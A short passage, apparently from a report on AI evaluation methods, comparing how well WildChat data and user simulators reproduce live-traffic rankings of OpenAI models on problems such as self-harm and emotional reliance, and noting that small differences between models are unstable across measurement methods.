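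Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with live traffic for five OpenAI models. They ranked the models separately for each kind of problem, including self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is better than chance but low enough that the WildChat ranking could easily be wrong for a particular problem. Zhu and colleagues' best simulator had a higher correlation, 0.818, but only across versions of Ash and for all its faults combined.

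Large differences between models seem to persist more often than small ones when the test method changes. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o through both of ChatGPT's interfaces, but whether GPT-5.1 beat its predecessor depended on the measurement. A developer deciding whether to release an update usually faces the second situation, where two similar models differ by a few percentage points.
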